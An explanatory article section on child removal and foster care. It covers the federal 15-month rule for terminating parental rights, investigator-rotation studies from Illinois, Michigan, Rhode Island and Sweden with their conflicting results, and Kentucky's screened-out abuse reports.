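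Agencies often decide on removal early, with little information. In Michigan, half of the children who enter foster care do so within 10 days of the start of the investigation (Gross and Baron, 2021, *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*). Some children may return home quickly because of what the agency learned in the next few weeks.

The best research on the effects of foster care provides little evidence about these short stays, because it covers placements that averaged 19 months in Michigan and 25 months in Sweden. A child who spends four nights with strangers may suffer lasting distress or recover within weeks, and this research cannot show which is more common.

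### The 15-month rule

The Adoption and Safe Families Act, a federal law passed in 1997, generally requires a state to ask a court to terminate parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the most recent 22 months in foster care. The count starts when a court first finds that the child has been abused or neglected, or 60 days after the removal, whichever is earlier.

Separate stays in care are added together toward the 15 months, so a child who spends eight months in care, six months back with the parents and another seven months in care reaches the limit 21 months after the count began. Trial visits home do not count.

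The law has three exceptions. The state need not file if a relative is caring for the child, if the agency has documented a compelling reason why termination would not be in the child's interest, or if the agency has not provided the services it considered necessary for a safe return. The third can protect a mother who waited half a year for a drug treatment place that the agency was supposed to arrange. But the agency writes the case plan and documents any compelling reason, so a parent may need a lawyer to argue that an exception applies.

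In some cases the state must file without waiting 15 months, for example if the parents abandoned an infant or a parent killed another of their children. After filing, the state still has to prove its grounds by clear and convincing evidence before a court can end the parents' rights.

Many families come close to the deadline or pass it. Children in Michigan spent an average of 17 months in foster care. Afterward, 47 percent returned to their parents, 34 percent went to adoptive parents or legal guardians, and 9 percent left because they had turned 18. Nationally, 51 percent went home in 2015. Gross and Baron's figures are several years old, but they show that many children who enter care do not return to their parents.

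Parents can appeal a termination of their rights, and some states let a court restore those rights in limited circumstances, usually when an older child has not found an adoptive family. Once another family has adopted the child, the parents have almost no way to regain their rights.

Sweden keeps a removal legally reversible for much longer. Parents retain custody while their child is in care, the authorities must reconsider the placement every six months, and adoption requires both parents' consent. This disadvantages some children, because the authorities can move a child who has lived with one foster family since birth if the parents become able to provide a suitable home. Even so, only 26 percent of the court-ordered placements that ended in 2019 ended with the family reunited. Another 24 percent became voluntary placements.

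### How researchers compare similar children

Children who have been in foster care do worse later in life than other children, but most were worse off before they entered it. To separate the effect of removal from the effect of whatever led to it, economists use the way agencies assign cases. In Michigan, a new referral usually goes to the next investigator in a rotation. Some investigators remove children more often than others, so two similar families can face different chances of losing a child because of which investigator was next.

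The basic calculation is:

effect of removal = (average outcome with strict investigators − average outcome with lenient investigators) / (share removed by strict investigators − share removed by lenient investigators)

In an invented example, a strict investigator and a lenient one each handle 1,000 similar children. The strict investigator removes 50 and the lenient one removes 20. Over the next few years, the agency again investigates 200 of the strict investigator's children and 206 of the lenient one's. The 30 additional removals led to six fewer repeat investigations, so removal reduced a child's chance of another investigation by 6/30, or 20 percentage points.

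The result applies only to those 30 children, whose placement in care depended on which investigator they got. A child with repeated fractures would probably have entered care under either investigator, and a child with one missed dental appointment would probably have stayed home under either. Children of both kinds are in each group, so they do not contribute to the difference. Gross and Baron estimate that about 5 percent of the investigated children they studied were borderline in this sense.

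The method needs very large samples, because a difference of six investigations in 1,000 could easily be chance. It also assumes that strict investigators affect children only by removing them more often. If these investigators also refer more parents to drug treatment, the estimated effect of removal will include the effect of the treatment.

### Four places, four results

Joseph Doyle introduced this method to research on foster care in two studies of Illinois, published in 2007 and 2008. He studied children investigated at ages 5 to 15, using data from 1990 to 2003. In borderline cases, children placed in foster care later earned about $1,300 less per quarter than they would have if they had stayed at home. They were also much more likely to become delinquent and to be arrested as adults.

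Gross and Baron found the opposite in Michigan. They followed 186,250 public school students in grades 1 to 11 through 242,233 investigations between 2008 and 2016. Removal reduced a borderline child's chance of being an alleged victim in a later investigation from 25.5 percent to about 12 percent. Attendance rose by the equivalent of 10 school days a year, and math scores improved by about a third of a standard deviation, though the evidence for the math result is weaker. The gains were concentrated among children aged 10 or younger.

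In the first year, when most of the removed children were still in care, they did no better or worse than similar children at home. The gains came later, after 85 percent of the borderline children had returned to their parents. Gross and Baron think this was mainly because parents changed while their children were away, with help from social workers and paid services. The Michigan results therefore support temporary removal followed by a return home, but they are not evidence for terminating parental rights, which few of these families experienced.

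Later investigations could fall even if children were no safer, because teachers might hesitate to report a family that had just got its child back. For similar reasons, Grimon and Mills warn that repeat referrals are a noisy measure of children's welfare. Gross and Baron checked whether later investigations of removed children were more likely to confirm maltreatment, as they would be if people had reported only the worst cases. They found no sign of this, but the margin of error was more than 20 percentage points in each direction. The gains in attendance are better evidence, because schools record attendance whether or not anyone suspects abuse.

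The Michigan study excluded children too young for school, who make up a large share of those in care. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) examined confirmed cases in Rhode Island from 2000 to 2015. Among girls investigated before they turned six, removal raised later test scores by almost 1.4 standard deviations and reduced the chance of repeating a grade by 43 percentage points. For boys of the same age, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether removal helped or hurt. The study found no clear effects on children who were six or older.

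An improvement of 1.4 standard deviations would take a girl from about the 9th percentile to the middle of her class. That is much larger than the effect of the Perry Preschool program, a well-known early education experiment, on girls' scores, and part of it is probably due to chance. Gross and Baron also criticize an earlier version of the study for using only confirmed cases, because the same investigator decides whether to confirm the allegation and whether to remove the child. When they limited their own data in the same way, the benefits of removal became much smaller. Bald and colleagues tested a limited set of unconfirmed cases and found no significant link between how often investigators dismissed allegations and how often they removed children.

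The Swedish study used judges instead of investigators. Helénsdotter collected court files from 2001 to 2019 and linked them to national records of deaths, hospital visits and crimes. In the largest sample, 250 judges made 19,185 decisions about 18,079 children. Swedish courts also assign these cases by rotation, and the judge decides only whether to remove the child, usually after a single hearing of about an hour. The judge therefore has few other ways to affect the child's life, which makes the method more reliable here than with investigators.

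For borderline children, removal raised the risk of dying by the year they turned 19 from 1.8 percent to nearly 9 percent, an increase of 6.8 percentage points. Most of the additional deaths were suicides by children still in care. Among children old enough to harm themselves, the increase was already visible nine months after the ruling. Removed children also had fewer planned psychiatric appointments and more hospital stays for mental illness.

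Helénsdotter then read case notes and official investigations of the unnatural deaths. Poor care, including long interruptions in psychiatric treatment and inadequate supervision, had contributed to more than half of them. Treatment can be interrupted when a child moves to another area, because the child has to join a new clinic's waiting list and the parents, authorities and foster home must coordinate to book the appointment. Violence or harmful influence from other children in care had contributed to a fifth of the deaths.

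| Place | Children studied | Effect of removal on borderline children |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ages 5 to 15, data from 1990–2003 | Lower earnings, more delinquency and adult crime |
| Michigan | Grades 1 to 11, 2008–2016 | Fewer later investigations, better attendance |
| Rhode Island | Under 6, 2000–2015 | Better school results for girls, unclear for boys |
| Sweden | All ages, 2001–2019 | More deaths, chiefly suicides |

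### Why the results differ

The children had different experiences in care. Foster children in Illinois typically stayed in care more than two years longer than those in Michigan in a later period, and 45 percent lived in at least three homes, compared with 31 percent in Michigan. The Illinois data also mostly come from before agencies placed as many children with relatives. In Sweden, half of the children spent time in a group home or institution within six months of the ruling, while 9 percent of Michigan's foster children were living in such places in 2015.

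The children also differed. About half of those in the Swedish study had problems such as crime or drug use, which are legal grounds for removal in Sweden. Many were teenagers, an age group for which the Michigan study found no clear benefit. A 15-year-old whom a Swedish judge sends to an institution is in a very different situation from a seven-year-old in Michigan who moves in with an aunt because of neglect. The Swedish deaths are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a young child flagged by a hotline score.

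"Borderline" also means something different in the American and Swedish studies. In the American studies, investigators disagreed over whether a child should enter care. In Sweden, a caseworker, a supervisor and a local committee had already agreed on removal, the families had refused to consent, and only the judge's approval was in doubt. In *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), a university announcement of the findings, Helénsdotter warned that the results may not apply to voluntary placements and are not a reason to stop court-ordered care.

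Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. The Michigan study did not examine deaths or psychiatric care, so it could have missed a small increase in suicides among children whose attendance improved on average. The Swedish results concern the most serious harm that can happen to a child, but that harm remained uncommon even among children the courts removed.

A caseworker cannot use any of these studies to decide what to do about a particular family. Removal can benefit children on average and still badly harm some of them, and a removal that improves a child's math scores can still be unlawful if there was time to ask a judge first and nobody did. The studies are more useful to officials deciding whether their agency should remove somewhat more or fewer children, because such a change would affect the borderline cases. They would need results from a foster care system like their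 own.

### When a child stays in danger at home

Leaving a child at home can also cause irreversible harm. A court that refuses a removal today can order one next month, but that helps only if the child has not been killed or severely injured in the meantime. Swedish authorities cannot file a second petition on the same grounds. Of the children whose first petition a court refused, 19.5 percent entered care after a second one, with an average of two and a half years between the two cases.

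On November 27, 2023, first responders in Louisville, Kentucky, found an eight-year-old girl who weighed 22 pounds. A year earlier, the state's child protection agency had screened out a report that she had had infections and was not being bathed properly. She survived, according to *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026), part of an investigation by the news site Kentucky Lantern.

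A Kentucky panel that reviews deaths and near-deaths from suspected abuse or neglect found earlier screened-out reports in 79 cases in 2024 and 63 in 2025, according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026). LINK nky reported that the panel's annual report covered 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths in fiscal 2024. If the 79 cases belong to that group, about a third of the group had an earlier screened-out report.

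According to CWLA's *Kentucky 2026* (2026), Kentucky received 91,234 referrals in 2024 and screened in 44,353, or 48.6 percent, which is slightly more than the national share. By a different count, the state investigated 58,778 reports in 2025. Among the reports it did not investigate, it found that 33,827 did not meet its criteria and flagged another 27,695 as needing resources.

Children in danger are hard to find among the closed referrals. The state closed 46,881 referrals in 2024, or nearly 600 for each of the 79 cases. Investigating all of them would have roughly doubled the agency's work, and its caseworkers already averaged 30 cases each in June 2026, above the state's legal limit of 25. In 2016 the review panel warned that screening out "may also serve to control workload".

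More investigations would not have prevented every death either. In May 2022, a five-month-old girl named Scarlett died in eastern Kentucky in a bed she was sharing with three relatives. Months earlier, the agency had screened out a report about one of the adults in the home. But a caseworker had visited a month before she died and judged her sleeping arrangements appropriate.

In October 2026, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission completed a review of how the agency screens reports, at the request of an oversight committee. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* lists three common criticisms: the agency's criteria are narrower than state law, it does not link repeated reports, and its neglect questions do not distinguish neglect from poverty. The first two could lead agency staff to miss children in danger, and the third could lead them to investigate families who mainly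 need money.

Kentucky's screeners use Structured Decision Making. A predictive model counts earlier referrals automatically, so it would help most with the second criticism. If, to take an invented example, half of the 79 cases had been among the tenth of closed referrals with the highest scores, the state could have reached those families with about 120 investigations per case instead of nearly 600. It would still have investigated many families in which no child was going to die, although some of those children might have benefited in other ways, as the fall in injuries in the Colorado trial suggests.

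### The argument that foster care has a bad name

Some researchers think the debate exaggerates the harm that foster care does. In a June 2026 opinion article, *Foster care, in CT and elsewhere, is getting a bad rap*, Font and Putnam-Hornstein argued that caseworkers are not overzealous and have strong disincentives to place children in care. Putnam-Hornstein is one of the AFST's developers.

Baron and Gross (2022), in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, found that placement substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions among borderline children in Michigan. Critics could take the fact that former foster children make up close to a fifth of American prisoners as a sign that foster care leads to crime, but the Michigan finding is evidence against that for borderline children. It also suggests that investigators there were too reluctant to remove children, given the help available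 at home. If they had removed children too readily, the borderline ones should have gained nothing from removal or been worse off.

Critics can reply that if parents improved because they finally received treatment and close support, the agency might have achieved the same result without taking their children. Gross and Baron found that the services Michigan already offered to families at home had little measurable effect, so this would have required better services than the state had. They therefore call for more effective help at home rather than more removals.

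Critics can also point to the share of emergency removals that New York City judges reject as a sign that caseworkers still remove the wrong children despite pressure against placement. Caseworkers also face pressure to remove children, since a child's death after a case is closed can end a career. Both pressures probably vary in strength by agency and change after a scandal.

Official figures may also understate the harm done in care. Federal data recorded maltreatment of 0.71 percent of Michigan's foster children while they were in care, but the data count only cases that someone reported and the agency confirmed. In a Swedish survey that Helénsdotter cites, 25 percent of children in care said that staff or foster parents had abused them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the countries differ and children with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey.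 An agency could use hospital records to get a better estimate, as the Colorado researchers did for children at home.
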